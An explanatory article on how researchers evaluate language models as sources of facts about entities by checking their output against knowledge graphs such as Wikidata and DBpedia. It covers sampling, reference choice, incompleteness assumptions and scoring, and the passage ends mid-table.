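# How reliable language models are as sources of facts about entities, and how to check them against knowledge graphs

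## Language models as a source of facts about entities

A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. In the process, it stores many facts, so a user can ask it for an encyclopedia-style description of a person, a city or a film, or for a list of facts ready to load into a database. Some of the output is false, some is hard to verify, and some true facts are missing. To measure these problems, researchers compare the output with curated sources, mainly Wikipedia and the databases Wikidata and DBpedia.

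The subject of such a description is an entity: a particular thing that can have its own encyclopedia entry, such as a person, city, company, event or film. Vannevar Bush is one. He was an American engineer who headed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War, and his 1945 essay "As We May Think" described the memex, an imagined desk for storing and linking documents. A database holds facts about him as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object:

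- (Vannevar Bush, place of birth, Everett)
- (Vannevar Bush, educated at, Tufts College)
- (Vannevar Bush, notable work, As We May Think)

A knowledge graph, which many researchers call a "knowledge base", is a database of triples in which each entity has its own identifier. The triples form a graph because the object of one can be the subject of another. Everett, for example, also has an entry with its own facts. Volunteers write Wikidata, while software fills DBpedia largely from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, put Wikidata at 113 million entities and 1.62 billion statements, and DBpedia at 3.8 million entities and 75 million statements. Bush's Wikidata identifier is Q299595, which other databases can reuse to make clear which person they mean, as micro-histories.ch does in its *Vannevar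 Bush* entry.

A model's answer comes with no identifiers, no sources and no fixed wording. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for facts about Vannevar Bush, then about the entities in the answer, and so on until they had 100 million triples. GPTKB's *Vannevar Bush* record has 54 statements and looks much like a database entry, but it cites nothing, and the model's answer doesn't identify which John Bush is Vannevar's son. This record uses the relation "birthPlace", while the later version uses "placeOfBirth", so a program has to work out that the two mean the same before it can compare them. The triple (Vannevar Bush, developedBy, differential analyzer) has its subject and object reversed, since Bush developed the differential analyzer, a calculating machine.

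Adding identifiers afterwards can introduce errors. The later GPTKB record for Bush has the identifier E0, but one of the statements attached to it is about Vannevar Morgan, the main character of the novel *The Fountains of Paradise*. This is an error in entity linking, the task of deciding which entry a name stands for. Running prose adds the further step of separating facts, because one sentence often contains several. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write whole encyclopedia articles, and one sentence of their sample article on Bush gives both his birthplace and his university.

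The LLMpedia articles are examples of closed-book generation, in which the model writes from what it stored in training, without search or supplied documents. In grounded generation, it writes from documents or triples that it retrieves or is given. Error rates for the two measure different things, because a false statement in closed-book text comes from the model, while one in grounded text may come from a bad source or a misreading of a good one. Saeed and Razniewski kept retrieval out of the writing stage because outside passages make it hard to tell the model's memory from copied text.

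### The LAMA test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of querying a language model as if it were a database. To build a knowledge graph from text, engineers needed a chain of programs to find names, resolve pronouns, link names to entries and extract relations, and errors accumulated along the chain. A language model needed no fixed list of relations and no human labelling, so researchers could try querying it directly.

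Their test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), turned triples into sentences with a gap. For each Wikidata relation, the researchers wrote one template by hand, such as "X was born in Y", then filled in the subject and left out the object. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap. The model ranked about 21,000 candidate words, and the main score was the share of facts for which it ranked the right word first. Two thirds of the facts came from Wikidata. The rest were births and deaths from Wikipedia, common-sense statements, and 305 rewritten reading-comprehension questions.

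The best model of the time, Google's BERT-large, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%. A conventional extraction program, which was given sentences stating the facts and generous help with matching names, reached 33.8%. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but 24.3% on relations that allow several values on both sides. In the separate set of births and deaths, it scored 16.1% on birthplaces and 1.4% on birth dates. Its wrong answers were mostly of the right type, and a reader who does not already know the answer cannot spot such errors. For example, it placed the birth of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti in Rome and ranked Florence, the correct answer, almost equally high.

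Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound, since another template might have produced the right word. Critics soon found that correct answers could also overstate what the model knew. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) inserted negations into the LAMA sentences or put a misleading word in front of them. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements, and the model could guess some answers from surface cues. For example, one LAMA sentence tests for the location of the London Jazz Festival, which is already in the festival's name.

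*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) added documents to the LAMA sentences and recorded how the predictions changed, an early comparison of closed-book and grounded answers. LAMA's format soon became outdated. It allowed only one-word objects, which ruled out an answer like "Office of Scientific Research and Development", and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) points out that gap-filling can underestimate the recall of newer models, which write from left to right. Sets of ordinary questions and answers replaced it, though many still follow LAMA's pattern of taking a triple, hiding the object and asking for it.

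### Four meanings of "reliable"

A model that guesses when it lacks a fact can give more correct answers about an entity than one that declines to answer, but it will also give more false ones. A count of correct answers therefore doesn't show how often the model's statements are true. To account for this, *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) counts wrong answers against a model and includes questions about things absent from its training data, where the right response is to make no claim.

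A user may instead need to know whether the model leaves facts out. The older GPTKB record lists six awards for Bush but omits the National Medal of Science, which he received in 1963 according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) history site. The omission doesn't make any statement in the record false, but it would mislead anyone who assumed the list was complete.

Unlike a database, a language model can give different answers to the same request. Hu and colleagues sent the same request about Bush 100 times. The answer had about 21 triples in 52 runs and about 38 in another 32. Even among the 52 runs with about 21 triples, the word-for-word overlap between answers averaged 0.67.

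Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated whole extractions ten times for each of three narrow topics, using GPT-4.1-mini with its randomness setting at zero. The number of entities stayed fairly steady, with a standard deviation of 12% to 18% of the mean, but the names varied much more. To compare two runs, the researchers divided the number of names found in both by the number of distinct names across the two. If one run yields Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar and the other yields Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, they share one of four names and score 0.25, even though the two temples are the same building. The runs scored 0.33 for ancient Babylon and 0.51 for the German stock index DAX 40.

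Some of that instability is only a difference in wording, as the temple example shows. When the researchers also accepted names with nearly identical meanings, between 58% and 69% of entities had a match in the other run. Stability also varied with popularity. Within the Babylon topic, the exact-match score was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most Wikidata statements and 0.22 for those with no Wikidata entry. A single run is therefore a sample of the answers a model can produce, and a less representative one for obscure entities. Stable answers can also be false, since a model can produce the same wrong birthplace every time.

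The last sense of "reliable" is that a reader can trace a statement to its source. A Wikidata statement can include a reference to a document, but a closed-book statement can't be traced this way because the model mixes information from millions of pages. An evaluator can still document how the statement was produced and checked. Saeed and Razniewski publish every prompt, article and verdict for LLMpedia, and contrast this with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates without disclosing its method. Readers of LLMpedia's records can see how a claim was generated and what evidence the checker used, but not which training document the model drew on.

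### Supported, refuted and unverifiable claims

To check a text, an evaluator divides it into self-contained factual statements, called claims, and compares each one with a curated source, called the reference. A claim is supported if the reference confirms it, refuted if the reference contradicts it, and unverifiable if the reference does neither.

Suppose the reference is an encyclopedia article on Bush that lists his honours and gives his birthplace as Everett. The claim that he was born in Everett is supported. The claim that he was born in Chelsea, the nearby town where he grew up, is refuted, because a person has only one birthplace. The older GPTKB record also gives him the Enrico Fermi Award, which is not in the article's list. That claim is unverifiable from the article, because articles often leave honours out and one award does not exclude another. It may well be false, and a complete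 list of the award's recipients could show that.

Saeed and Razniewski use the same three classes but label the last one "insufficient". *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses "entailed", "contradictory" and "neutral". Some older methods have only two classes, supported and not supported, so they put the Fermi Award and the birth in Chelsea in the same class. This loses important information because knowledge graphs and encyclopedias are incomplete and uneven. Wikipedia, for example, has thinner coverage of women and the Global South. If claims missing from the reference count as errors, a model that correctly describes a little-known Kenyan engineer gets a bad score. The vast majority of unsupported claims in LLMpedia were unverifiable, and a two-class method would have made them all look false.

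Treating the unverifiable claims as probably true would be just as wrong. Inventions tend to end up among them, since no reference covers an event that never took place. An editor can correct a refuted claim from the reference at hand but needs to find another source to decide an unverifiable one.

A verdict depends on the reference used, and good references sometimes conflict. Both GPTKB records give Bush's date of death as 28 June 1974, the date usually given, but AIP gives 30 June. A check against AIP alone would count the usual date as an error. For their BeQu benchmark, Giordano and Razniewski instruct the judge, the language model that assigns the verdicts, to answer "neutral" whenever the retrieved evidence conflicts.

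### Fixed questions and open requests

A test like LAMA covers only the facts that its author thought to ask about. Hu and colleagues call this availability bias, a term that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used for the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A test-writer who starts from Wikidata will ask about birthplaces and employers, because Wikidata has relations for them. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the first version of GPTKB, also produced 84,000 triples about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies, for which the researchers found no relation in Wikidata. The bias also hides errors. The same model kept inventing fictional characters by counting upwards, such as Agent 71 and then Agent 72, and few test-writers would think to ask about them.

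Another way to test a language model is to make an open request. Giordano and Razniewski contrast "What is the birth date of M.L. King?" with "Tell me everything you know about M.L. King", and evaluate the statements that the second kind of request produces. This is the closer test for someone who wants to publish generated descriptions, since the model will also choose the facts in those.

Open requests are also harder to run and interpret than fixed questions. Fixed questions come with known answers, but with an open request the evaluator must find evidence for whatever the model states. Two models asked about King will state different facts, so their scores are based on different items, some easier to get right than others. A fact missing from the answer may still be in the model and might appear in reply to a direct question. Giordano and Razniewski therefore describe a model's knowledge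 only in terms of its observed output. Hu and colleagues say GPTKB could equally be called a "belief base" because it contains false and inconsistent statements.

An open request still leaves the experimenter some influence. The experimenter words the prompt, and also picks the entities unless they come from the model's own answers, as in GPTKB. BeQu's standard prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for others, which is bound to affect how much the model writes. Fixed questions are better when the kind of fact needed is known in advance, for instance when an organisation only wants to fill in missing birth dates.

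Both methods follow much the same order. The evaluator chooses the entities and fixes the reference before seeing any output, then prompts the model and records the prompt's wording, the model version and the settings. If the output is prose, the evaluator divides it into claims. For each claim, the evaluator finds the right entry in the reference and retrieves the evidence. Saeed and Razniewski searched with the entity's name alone, so that a generated article could not influence the choice of evidence used to check it. The judge then assigns a verdict to each claim, and people check a sample of the verdicts to learn how often the judge errs. Finally, the evaluator calculates the share of claims with each verdict and the share of the reference's facts that the output states.

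## Choosing the entities and the reference

Before prompting the model, an evaluator has to choose which entities to ask about and which source to check the answers against. Either choice can change the same model's score by many percentage points.

### Where the entities come from

A sampling frame is the list from which a sample is drawn. A common frame is the set of Wikipedia article titles, from which Giordano and Razniewski drew 10,000 at random for BeQu. Every title has an article to check against, and each of those 10,000 also has a Wikidata entry. A score from this frame applies only to subjects that Wikipedia's editors thought worth an article, which leaves out many local companies, minor officials and village schools.

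Wikidata is a wider frame than Wikipedia, because an entity can have an entry there without having a Wikipedia article. The subjects in LAMA all have a Wikipedia page. For *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) kept LAMA's 41 Wikidata relations but sampled up to 100,000 subject-relation pairs for each from the whole of Wikidata. They then measured the share of facts BERT recovered when they accepted only its most confident answers, with the cut-off set so that 90% of accepted answers were correct. The share fell from 52% on LAMA to 4% on the wider sample for company headquarters, and from 60% to 1% for capitals, but only from 68% to 61% for people's native languages. Some of the drop comes from objects of more than one word, which BERT could not produce, rather than from obscure subjects. LAMA excluded such objects, but they make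 up nearly half of the new sample.

A random sample of Wikidata entities would be an odd test of encyclopedia writing. In July 2026, Wikidata had 45.5 million entries for scholarly articles and 77.3 million for everything else, according to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2026). About 24% of its entities have no label, and *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) reports that most of those without an English label are stars, galaxies and internal Wikimedia categories. An evaluator sampling from Wikidata therefore has to decide first which classes of entity matter.

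To compare groups of entities, the evaluator can divide the sampling frame into those groups and draw a fixed number from each. BeQu samples 100 entities from each of ten domains, such as persons, events and plants, and separately samples 200 from each of three popularity groups. Comparing the popularity groups shows whether errors are concentrated among obscure entities, as they often are in tests of single facts.

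BeQu measures popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity, while other tests use the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, or its page views. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of language models from the rare facts they can supply, compared the last two measures. The number of language editions had a correlation of 0.50 with the share of models that answered correctly, over 557 questions. Page views had a correlation of 0.77 on the 78 questions with data, and the number of editions added nothing once page views were taken into account. Page views look like the better basis for strata, though 78 questions is a small sample.

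The model can also supply the entities, as in GPTKB. This frame avoids availability bias, but it includes things that do not exist. Ghosh and colleagues sampled entities at each step away from the starting entity and found an average of 43% of them in Wikidata. The frame also reflects the model's slant, with 32% of the cities in GPTKB v1.5 located in the United States. It suits an audit of everything a model would add to a database, but it misses entities the model never mentions.

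The entities missing from Wikidata are a useful separate sample. Some are real but obscure, some are alternative spellings of entities that Wikidata contains, and some do not exist. Telling them apart requires a search outside Wikidata, which takes more work, but leaving them out would hide the part of the output where errors are hardest to notice.

Asking about invented entities tests whether a model declines to answer. BeQu includes 100 of them, such as the Valdora Strait, the National Archive of Future Events and the Dresden U-Bahn (Dresden exists but has no underground railway). The correct response is an empty list, so the evaluator needs no reference and can just count the statements the model returns. A model can do well on this test and still make false statements about real entities. The list also has to be kept current, because an invented entity such as the iPhone 19 Pro, one of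 the 100, may later become real.

### How weighting changes the average

Suppose that 90% of a model's statements are correct for popular entities, 70% for moderately popular ones and 40% for obscure ones. The average depends on how the groups are weighted. BeQu's popularity groups provide realistic shares of entities: 5% have at least 50 Wikidata statements, 33% have 20 to 49, and 62% have fewer than 20. To weight by statements, assume that the model writes 40, 20 and 8 statements per entity in the three groups. To weight by readers, assume that popular entities attract 80% of readers, moderately popular ones 15% and obscure ones 5%.

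| Weighting | Popular | Middling | Obscure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By entity | 5% | 33% | 62% | 52.4% |
| By statement written | 15% | 49% | 37% | 62.0% |
| Equal groups | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| By reader traffic | 80% | 15% | 5% | 84.5% |

The entity-weighted figure is 0.05 × 90 + 0.33 × 70 + 0.62 × 40 = 52.4. This is the right figure for a publisher who wants an article on every entity in the frame and cares about the typical article. The traffic-weighted figure is closer to what readers will experience, but it can be high even when most of the articles are poor. An evaluator who draws 200 entities from each group and takes a plain mean is weighting the groups equally, which doesn't correspond to any real use.

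Evaluators often weight results by statement without meaning to. If they draw from a single pool of all the statements, entities the model wrote more about count for more. For BeQu's main results, Giordano and Razniewski avoid this by drawing an entity first and then one of its triples, so each entity counts equally.

Anyone who has the results for each group can calculate all four averages from the same checked claims. If the evaluator checks 200 independent claims per group, the entity-weighted average has a 95% margin of error of about 4.7 percentage points, most of which comes from the obscure group. Further checks should therefore focus on obscure entities if the entity-weighted average matters, and on popular ones if the traffic-weighted average does.

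### Filters for "suitable" entities

Most evaluators discard some of the entities they draw. BeQu requires each entity to have a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements, and it excludes disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a name. A language model then scores each candidate from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, how unambiguous its name is and how well it would serve as a test. BeQu excludes candidates that score below 3 on any of these criteria.

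Such filters are practical because almost every claim would be unverifiable with a two-sentence article as the reference. But well-documented subjects also appear most often in training data. If a filter keeps all the popular entities in the example above, two thirds of the middling ones and a quarter of the obscure ones, the entity-weighted average rises from 52.4% to 61.4% without any improvement in the model.

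Even a low minimum number of statements per entity can remove a large part of the long tail. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) collected 1,243 triples for 50 of DBpedia's top 1,000 entities but only 208 for 50 random ones, or about 25 per entity compared with 4. Statement counts can also make an entity look better described than it is. When Peng and colleagues dropped scholarly articles and links to outside catalogues from Wikidata, the average fell from 21.3 facts per entity to 5.3. If a filter counts catalogue numbers, an entity can pass it with very few facts that anyone would put in a description.

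Including only entities with unambiguous names removes difficult cases, and more of them from some countries than from others. A model that confuses namesakes will therefore score higher than it would on a test that included them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that, in a sample of computer scientists, models correctly identified 22.6% of those with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with uniquely spelled names, after adjusting for citation counts.

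BeQu still includes obscure entities. Its median article has just 311 words, and the filtering model scored candidates almost one point higher than human raters did, which let more obscure entities through. But each list took about 12 hours to build, mainly because so many candidates were unsuitable. Reporting how many candidates each filter rejected would let readers judge how much of the frame the score still represents.

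### Four kinds of reference

Commonly used references differ in how many facts they contain and how easily a program can compare those facts with a model's output.

| Reference | Coverage | Structure | Freshness | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Over 120 million entities, many with few facts | Triples with identifiers, dates and ranks | Open to edits at any time, but some values are years old | Sources for single statements, with gaps |
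| DBpedia | A few million entities, mostly from Wikipedia | Triples with a curated set of relations | No newer than the Wikipedia text behind it | Leads back to the Wikipedia article |
| Wikipedia text | Fewer entities than Wikidata, more detail on each | Prose | Open to edits at any time | Footnotes, some to books or paywalled pages |
| Selected web pages | Widest | Prose of uneven quality | Depends on the page and the search date | Leads to a page, which may copy another |

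Wikidata editors can add qualifiers to a plain triple, such as a date or a method of measurement. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) gives the example of the per capita income of Albany in New Zealand, supported by the 2018 census. Editors also rank statements as preferred, normal or deprecated (*Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, 2026). The design allows for a "plurality of facts", in the words of *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021), so two conflicting values can both be recorded.

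These ranks affect the verdicts because Wikidata's "truthy" download includes only the best-ranked statements for each relation. If editors have marked a city's latest population as preferred, the download omits earlier figures, so a model's correct figure for 2010 has no match. The full download includes the earlier figures but also deprecated statements, which the evaluator must exclude.

DBpedia is easier to use because its relations are more uniform, but it covers less. *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity* (2023) measured how many of ChatGPT's correct statements a program could confirm. The program confirmed 85.3% of them using a service that combines many linked knowledge graphs, 6.2% more than with DBpedia alone. Even with the larger collection, it could not confirm about one correct fact in seven, although the subjects were fairly well known.

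Prose references fill some of these gaps, but they require a judge that can read them. BeQu combines each entity's Wikipedia article with up to 20 web pages. The articles average 623 words, and the web pages add about 19,000 words per entity. A language model extracted 94 triples per entity from the web pages, compared with 17 from the article. The collection is still far from complete. In a test on 100 entities, 20 pages contained 55% of the information in 50 pages and 41% of the information in 200. An "unverifiable" verdict from BeQu therefore often means that the evidence was on a page outside the collection.

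The age of the reference matters most for living people and active organisations. Giordano and Razniewski classified 100 random BeQu entities and judged that the facts would never change for 46%, were unlikely to change for 29% and were likely to change for 25%. They collected the reference pages in March 2026 and questioned the models in September and October. A fixed copy of the pages lets others repeat the evaluation, but evaluators should compare its date with the end of each model's training. An out-of-date job title misinforms the reader, though it may match the training data.

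### When the reference does not mention a fact

If a model states something that the graph does not contain, the verdict depends on what the evaluator assumes about the graph. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, define the usual assumptions by comparing the actual graph, K, with an imaginary ideal graph, Kⁱ, that contains every true statement in its domain:

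- Under the closed-world assumption, a statement missing from K is also missing from Kⁱ, so it is false.
- Under the open-world assumption, a statement missing from K may or may not be in Kⁱ, so its truth is unknown.
- Under the partial-completeness assumption, if K has at least one object for a subject and relation, it has all of them, and any other object is false. If K has none, the truth is unknown.

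*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) expresses the closed-world and partial-completeness assumptions as tests of whether the graph is complete for a subject s and a relation r. The closed-world test always returns "true". The partial-completeness test returns "true" only if the graph contains r(s, o) for some object o.

Suppose a model names four children of a person: Ana, Ben, Carla and David. The graph lists Ana, Ben and Carla.

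| Assumption | Verdict on David | Supported share | Precision on decided claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | Refuted | 75% | 75% |
| Open-world | Unverifiable | 75% | 100% |
| Partial-completeness | Refuted | 75% | 75% |

The supported share is 3/4 under every assumption, since three of the four claims have a match. Precision on decided claims leaves out the unverifiable ones, so it is 3/3 under the open-world assumption and 3/4 under the others. The closed-world and partial-completeness assumptions differ when the graph lists no children. All four claims are then refuted under the closed-world assumption, but unverifiable under the partial-completeness assumption, as they are under the open-world assumption. Precision can't be calculated under either of these last two, because no claims are decided.

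A separate count of the person's children can show whether the graph's list is complete. If the graph names three children but records that the person has four, the list is incomplete, and David may well be the missing one. If it records three, and the three names are right, David is an error. Razniewski and colleagues call such a count a cardinality assertion.

Neither assumption suits every case. A strict open-world assumption never allows the answer "no". *Machine Knowledge* (2020) points out that a graph with 500 songs by Bob Dylan still could not rule out that he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, unless it named another composer. The closed-world assumption works for a payroll database, where every employee must have a record, but for people in Wikidata it would count a model's true statement as an error whenever the graph lacked that fact.

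Partial completeness is a good approximation for some relations. In the experiments that Razniewski and colleagues review, it worked very well for birthplace, nationality and gender, where most people have one value or very few. Spouses were the exception among ten relations. Even a method that combined several clues could not reliably tell whether someone had more spouses than the graph listed. The assumption is also risky for awards. In the review's example, a graph lists two of Marie Curie's 37 awards, so assuming partial completeness would mean treating the other 35 as false.

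A statement that is missing from Wikidata can still be true. Veseli and colleagues had BERT fill gaps in Wikidata and asked human annotators to check the answers. Using only confident predictions, they estimated that 90% of the new statements about citizenship and 82% of those about native language were correct. Closed-world scoring would have marked all of them as false because they were not in Wikidata. They had picked relations on which BERT did well, so these percentages do not apply to missing facts in general.

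It makes sense to set the rule for each relation before looking at any output. For example, partial completeness suits dates and places of birth, while the open-world assumption suits awards, employers and children unless a count or a complete list is available.

### Errors in Wikidata and Wikipedia

Researchers have measured particular kinds of fault in Wikidata more often than its overall error rate. One kind is the violation of a type constraint, a rule about which classes of thing can appear in a relation. Peng and colleagues report about 6 million violations, but many of the flagged facts are valid. For example, the constraint checker flags the statement that Max, an animal, has *The Mask* as a notable work, because the rule did not allow for animal actors. Their automatic cleaning discarded 7% of the facts it processed because of missing or incorrect types. The discarded facts include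 true ones, and the cleaning leaves in false facts that break no rule, such as a birth in the wrong city.

Classes are a weak point in Wikidata. Before the cleaning, one chain of links made a film a kind of "condition". *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) traces many contradictions in which an entity belonged to two classes that should have no members in common. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) confirms further classification errors. The check on a model's claim about an entity's class should therefore be less strict than the check on its claim about a date.

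For individual facts about obscure entities, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* provides an unusually detailed audit. It covered 557 questions built from Wikidata and compared about 120 facts with the web, with these results:

| Fact | Share confirmed on the web |
|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% |
| Founding year | about 95% |
| Founder | 75% |
| Sculptor of a work | about 70% |
| Screenwriter | 50% |
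| Headquarters | 25% |

Each percentage is rough because so few checks were spread over more than ten types of fact, but the reasons for the failures are informative. Headquarters go out of date. For example, Wikidata still placed Roku, the electronics company, in Los Gatos, which the company left for San Jose in 2019. The entry for Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* listed the foundry that cast it, rather than Giacometti, as the creator. Wikidata would seem an excellent reference to an evaluator who used only founding years but unusable to one who used only headquarters.

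*EvoWiki* (2024), a test of changing knowledge, had a similar problem. Four researchers checked 180 of its questions and traced the inaccurate answers mainly to noise in Wikidata.

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) measured how often English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They sampled 700 facts at random and used a program to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. The program flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). This is a minimum because the program may have missed some contradictions and cannot detect a false fact that appears only once.

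History had the highest rate, at 17.7%, followed by technology at 9.4% and mathematics at 5.6%. These rates are well above the overall rate and come from small parts of the sample, so the order of the topics is more useful than the exact figures. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, more than half concerned numbers, and 23% differed by a single unit, often a year. If a judge treats 1911 and 1912 as a contradiction, it will sometimes be detecting a disagreement between two Wikipedia articles.

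Wikipedia's contradictions carry over into tests built on it. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims that annotators labelled as supported or refuted. Semnani and colleagues found that other passages in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of its "supported" claims. In one case, an article says that a French nobleman received a dukedom in 1515, but a table on another page gives the date as 1492. The verdict on a model's claim about the date would depend on which page the search found.

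Wikipedia's footnotes also support its claims less often than they seem to. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) studied 1,485 articles about people. The rest of the article did not support 19.3% of the claims in the opening section, especially dates and places of birth and death, which are among the facts that evaluators test most. Of the claims with a freely accessible source, 26.5% were not supported by it. GPT-4o-mini made these judgements, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate, about the same as their agreement with one another. The unsupported claims may still be true, since the evidence may be in a book or in a footnote to another sentence. But an evaluator who needs to trace each fact to an original document will often be unable to trace it beyond Wikipedia.

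### Rechecking disputed facts

When a model and its reference disagree, the reference is sometimes wrong. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) examined such conflicts in a task where models extracted facts from documents and linked the names to database entries. Two other models reviewed a sample of cases where the link differed from the official answer. They judged the official link incorrect in 65% of the cases for one extraction model and 63% for another. They also judged that 16% to 21% of the facts marked wrong were supported by the document but missing from the official answers. No human checked these judgements. The percentages cover only disputed cases, where errors in the official answers are more common, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole answer key.

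The audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* led to 119 changes: 4 corrected facts, 64 reworded questions and 51 replacements. Most of the problems were in the questions, such as "In what year was Putnam founded?", which could refer to several places. A few were political, because Wikidata assigns a single country to places such as Cape Plaka in Crimea. Every question with a new answer moved from the hardest of the seven difficulty levels to the fifth, because models had been marked wrong for correct answers.

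A language model can do part of this work if it must rely on a document instead of its memory. In *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, Adam and Kliegr (2024) queried Wikidata for statements that should have a source but lack one, and found 53 about the Czech president Václav Havel alone. For each statement, their program searches the web, excluding Wikipedia, and gives a language model the paragraphs from the first five results, one at a time. The model must decide whether each paragraph directly proves the statement, and partial evidence counts as a failure. For example, the program used a web page listing previous winners to confirm that Havel had won the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize.

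Adam and Kliegr tested the accuracy of the method's final step on 1,719 true biomedical statements and as many false ones, using Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024. Of the statements it confirmed, 88% were true, but it confirmed only 44% of the true ones. These figures imply that it also confirmed about 6% of the false statements. In a database where 95% of statements are true, more than 99% of the confirmed statements would be true, but so would about 92% of the unconfirmed ones. The method is therefore useful for finding sources, but it is poor at finding errors because a person still has to check every statement it fails to confirm.

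Rechecking can also bias the result. If the evaluator reviews only the claims that the reference refuted, every correction raises the model's score. The evaluator also misses any errors that the model and the reference share. The recheck should therefore include a random sample of the supported claims.

### Circular evidence

A language model and the reference used to check it are likely to share errors, because models learn from the same sources that evaluators use as references. GPTKB contains tens of thousands of triples that give the file name of a logo, an album cover or a signature, and Ghosh and colleagues think GPT-4.1 memorised these names from sites such as Wikipedia or Wikidata. If a Wikipedia article gives the wrong founding year, the model may repeat the error, and a check against that article will count the wrong year as supported.

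A second reference helps only if its facts come from somewhere else. DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, and Wikidata imports a substantial amount from there, as Zhao and Takeda note. If a judge finds the same date in all three, it may still be one editor's mistake that was copied from Wikipedia. In line with Wikidata's own rules, *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring how well Wikidata documents an entity, does not count "imported from Wikimedia project" as a valid source. Web searches also return these sources. Wikipedia and Wikidata pages make up 21% of BeQu's web documents, and no other site accounts for more than 3%.

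Errors shared by the model and the reference can inflate a score by no more than the share of claims that rest on a wrong entry. If 3% of the reference's facts are false and the claims draw on its facts evenly, the inflation is at most about three points. Shared coverage probably matters more, because the model was almost certainly trained on an article about each subject in a sample of Wikipedia titles. The score will therefore be too optimistic for people and places without an article.

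Web evidence adds another risk, because a language model may have written the page. GPTKB, LLMpedia and Grokipedia are all online, and for an obscure subject one of them could be the only search result. The risk is greatest when the page comes from a close relative of the model under test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* examined questions on rare facts that two models had both answered wrongly. Versions built on the same base model gave the same wrong answer in 30% to 55% of cases, compared with about 2% for models from different companies. Among the exceptions, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36% to 50% of its wrong answers with several competitors' models, which suggests that its developers had trained it on text from other models.

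An evaluator can reduce the risk by excluding known AI-generated sites and copies of Wikipedia, and by saving the pages used as evidence so that others can inspect them. Accepting only pages from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, removes most machine-written text but also the evidence for recent events. The best independent checks are primary records, such as a company register or an award's own list of recipients. They take longer to consult, so they are most practical for checking a small random sample of the claims that the main reference supported.

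## Asking for single facts taken from a knowledge graph

The simplest check on a language model is to ask it for facts that a knowledge graph already contains. LAMA did this by hiding one word of a sentence, but newer tests ask for every correct answer at once. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a subject and a relation from the graph, such as Paraguay and "shares a land border with", and collect all the objects that the graph gives for the pair.
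2. Ask the model for the complete list of objects.
3. Link each name in the answer to an entity in the graph, or at least match it against the names that the graph records for that entity.
4. Compare the model's objects with the graph's.

Drawing a subject-relation pair is safer than drawing a single triple. An evaluator who drew only (Paraguay, shares a land border with, Bolivia) would mark "Brazil" wrong, although Paraguay borders both. Veseli and colleagues collected every valid object for each of their pairs to avoid this. Because the right answers are known in advance, a short program can check the model's answers without a judge.

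### Scoring a list of objects

The usual scores are precision, recall and F1. Kalo, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *LM-KBC 2023*, define them for a contest in which teams use language models to fill in knowledge-base entries:

- Precision = correct objects in the answer ÷ all objects in the answer
- Recall = correct objects in the answer ÷ all correct objects
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

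Paraguay has three neighbours: Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil. Suppose a model also names three countries, but lists Uruguay in place of Bolivia. Two of its three objects are correct, and it has found two of the three neighbours, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. Other answers separate the scores:

| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
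| Argentina, Brazil | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
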